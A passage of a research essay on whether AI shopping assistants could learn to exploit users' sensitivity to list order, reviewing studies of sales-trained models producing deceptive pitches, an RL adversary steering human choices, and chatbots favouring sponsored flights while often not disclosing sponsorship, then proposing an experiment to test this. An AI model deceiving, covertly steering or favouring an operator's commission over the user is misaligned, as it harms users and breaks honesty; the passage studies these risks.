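A company can also select for exploitation without training on sales, by A/B testing versions of its assistant and keeping whichever earns more. In the first two-product case, a version that lists A first 60% of the time sells it to 51% of users, compared with 50% for a version with no preference. Detecting that difference would take about 39,000 users per version, which is a lot for a laboratory but not for a popular shopping service. *TourMart* gives "do not mention higher-commission inventory first" as an example of the internal rules that platforms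 write for their assistants. It notes that outsiders can't check such rules, which can fail unnoticed when the model changes.

None of this shows that any company trains a deployed assistant on clicks or commissions. OpenAI's accuracy measure for its shopping model does not depend on the order of recommendations, so if OpenAI used it as a reward, it would not reward the model for choosing one order over another.

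An assistant that did learn from sales might learn to argue for a product before it learned to reorder the list, because the gradient grows with the size of the effect. In the e-book experiment, the models' arguments had about five times the effect of first place. Users rarely noticed placement, but many noticed the arguments, so training could come to favour order over argument if complaints reduced the reward.

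### Learning to win over simulated customers

In the closest experiment on training for sales, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. One method trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

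The trained models then competed with their original versions on new products. El and Zou also had GPT-4o check each pitch for claims that misrepresented the product:

| Model | Training | Share of contests won | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | — | 0.91% |
| | Preferred pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| | Text feedback | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama | None | — | 2.28% |
| | Preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
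| | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.60% |

In their summary, El and Zou report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%. With one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that would be about 27 deceptive pitches instead of 23, a difference that could easily be chance. Qwen's deception rate rose more, but its sales hardly improved, so deception doesn't seem to have caused the sales gains.

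Other parts of the study found larger changes, though not always in the same direction. When the models learned to write social media posts that would appeal to simulated readers, disinformation under text feedback rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% of Llama's.

The most relevant result for order effects is that a model can learn from simulated customers how to appeal to real people. Human participants chose between product descriptions by the original Llama and by the version trained with text feedback. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate with simulated customers. But each description covered one product, so the models had no chance to learn how to order a list.

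### A program that learned to steer people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs to influence people through the timing and order of events. They trained a small neural network to predict what people would do in a simple game. Then they used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the network towards a target. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

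In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could decide when. It tended to put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time.

Another experiment is closer to an order effect, because the adversary changed only the order of the trials. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which made up 10% of the 350 trials in every condition. People made 9.5 errors on average when the rare symbols came at random, and a separate group averaged 11.7 when the adversary chose when they appeared. The adversary used the same approach for everyone and had no information about how a particular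 person was doing.

This shows that a program can use a model of people to learn an order that changes what real people do. But the effect was only about two extra errors in 350 trials, and pressing a key by mistake is very different from choosing a laptop. The adversary's designers also gave it a narrow goal, whereas an assistant's training rewards many things at once.

How well such a program works depends on the simulated person it learned from. In the game with two squares, the adversary got the network that imitated people to choose the target 76.4% of the time, and real people to choose it 70% of the time. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm reached only 58.1% when Dezfouli and colleagues tested it on the same network. An assistant trained on simulated shoppers with the wrong position bias might likewise learn an order that has little effect on real ones.

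The same method can also serve people's interests. In an investment game, Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make both players' earnings equal. Each moved real participants towards its goal. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose using the pattern of rewards to detect whether a system is covertly steering its users. A similar audit for assistants would have to examine the order of lists rather than the pattern of rewards.

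### Sponsored flights

Language models often put an operator's interests ahead of the user's when a prompt encourages it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested favouring sponsoring airlines but did not require it. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other.

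Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. When a user asked to book a specific unsponsored flight, the models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of those cases.

These results are about the effects of prompts, not training. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so the models can't have learned in training which airlines to favour. Training may have taught them to follow operators' suggestions in general, but that is closer to obedience than to exploitation. The study also measured which flight a model recommended, not how it ordered a list.

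In one extension, Wu and colleagues told the models how much commission the operator would earn (1%, 10% or 20%) and how much money the user had. A model that had learned to maximise the operator's income should recommend the sponsored flight more often when the commission is higher. Most models responded to the user's finances, but they responded less consistently to the commission. This is evidence against the models having learned to pursue revenue, but it is weak because some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that there was little room for an increase.

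Obedience to instructions doesn't fully explain the models' behavior either. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. The experiment can't show whether something in their training caused this.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the study with ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight an average of 46.9% of the time, ranging from 17% to 81%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell to 1.0%. For the two OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0% to zero.

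The large drop shows that these recommendations depend heavily on the wording of the conversation. It doesn't rule out a habit learned in training, since a short request might suppress such a habit too. A table also puts the two prices side by side, which makes the more expensive flight harder to recommend. A table of several flights would still have a top row, so asking for a table might reduce biased recommendations without removing an order effect on the reader.

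### A direct test

Researchers could test for exploitation by training copies of the same model on simulated users who differ only in whether they respond to the order of options. In each conversation, the model would read about four laptops and choose the order of four saved descriptions, so it could influence the user only through their order. The system prompt would tell it to put the most suitable laptop first and would not mention promotion.

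The candidate list would show each laptop's commission, which the researchers would assign at random. If one brand always paid the most, the model might learn only to favour that brand. Random commissions would let researchers check whether the model had learned a rule that also applied to new products. They should also shuffle the list, so that the model's own position bias didn't affect the comparison.

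The simulated users could be a formula instead of a language model, since a language model might add its own position bias. A conditional logit with a bonus for first place would be enough. If two products are equally good, a bonus of 0.2 reproduces the earlier example, where 55% of users choose the first product and 45% choose the second. Users unaffected by order would have a bonus of zero.

Two kinds of users and two kinds of reward make four conditions. The gradient predicts a change in only one of them:

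| | Reward is the commission | Any purchase earns the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Order-sensitive users** | High-commission laptops move up | No change |
| **Order-blind users** | No change | No change |

If high-commission laptops also moved up with order-blind users, the cause could not be an order effect. The model might already associate a high commission with a good product, or treat the commission as a hint about what the operator wants. Testing an untrained model would help to identify such tendencies.

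After training, researchers would give each copy new pairs of laptop sets. The two sets in a pair would be identical except that two equally suitable laptops had swapped commissions. If a laptop comes first 80% of the time with the high commission and 30% with the low one, the higher commission has raised its chance of first place by 50 percentage points. Software can count first places directly from the lists, which avoids a problem Maier and colleagues had when they used a language model to classify replies. A limit on the length of the model's output made one rate come out at 4.7% when they had expected about 65%.

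Comparing laptops that suit the user equally well can show whether the model uses commission to break ties. To show exploitation, the test also needs laptops that suit the user less well. Researchers could make the high-commission laptop worse in small steps, for example by raising its price by $20 at a time, until the model stopped listing it first. The total price increase would measure how far the model had learned to favor commission over the user's interests.

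Each condition needs several separately trained copies, because chance can also move a model's preferences. In the two-product case with 400 simulated conversations per step, a model would need about 53,000 conversations to go from listing A first half the time to listing it first 90% of the time. Over the same number of conversations, a copy trained on order-blind users would typically drift by only about 4 percentage points, but larger models with more complicated rewards could drift further.

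In the last stage, researchers would randomly assign real people to see lists from copies trained on either order-sensitive or order-blind users, then record what they chose. Suppose, as a simplified example, that there are only two laptops, and that the order-sensitive copies put the high-commission one first 90% of the time and the order-blind copies 50% of the time. If people respond to order as strongly as the simulated users did, 54% of the first group and 50% of the second would choose the high-commission laptop. Detecting that difference would take about 2,450 people per group.

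The researchers could test whether people also ended up with worse products by giving each product a known value in points, as Fong and colleagues did in their shopping experiment. If people chose more high-commission products and earned fewer points, the model would have learned to exploit people's order effect. If their choices didn't change, it would have learned to exploit only the simulated users.

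A further version could let the model write its own descriptions. Researchers would save its replies and show them to new participants, keeping the model's order for one group and shuffling it for the other. Any difference between the groups would come from the order the model had learned, and any advantage the high-commission laptops kept after shuffling would come from the wording or the products themselves.
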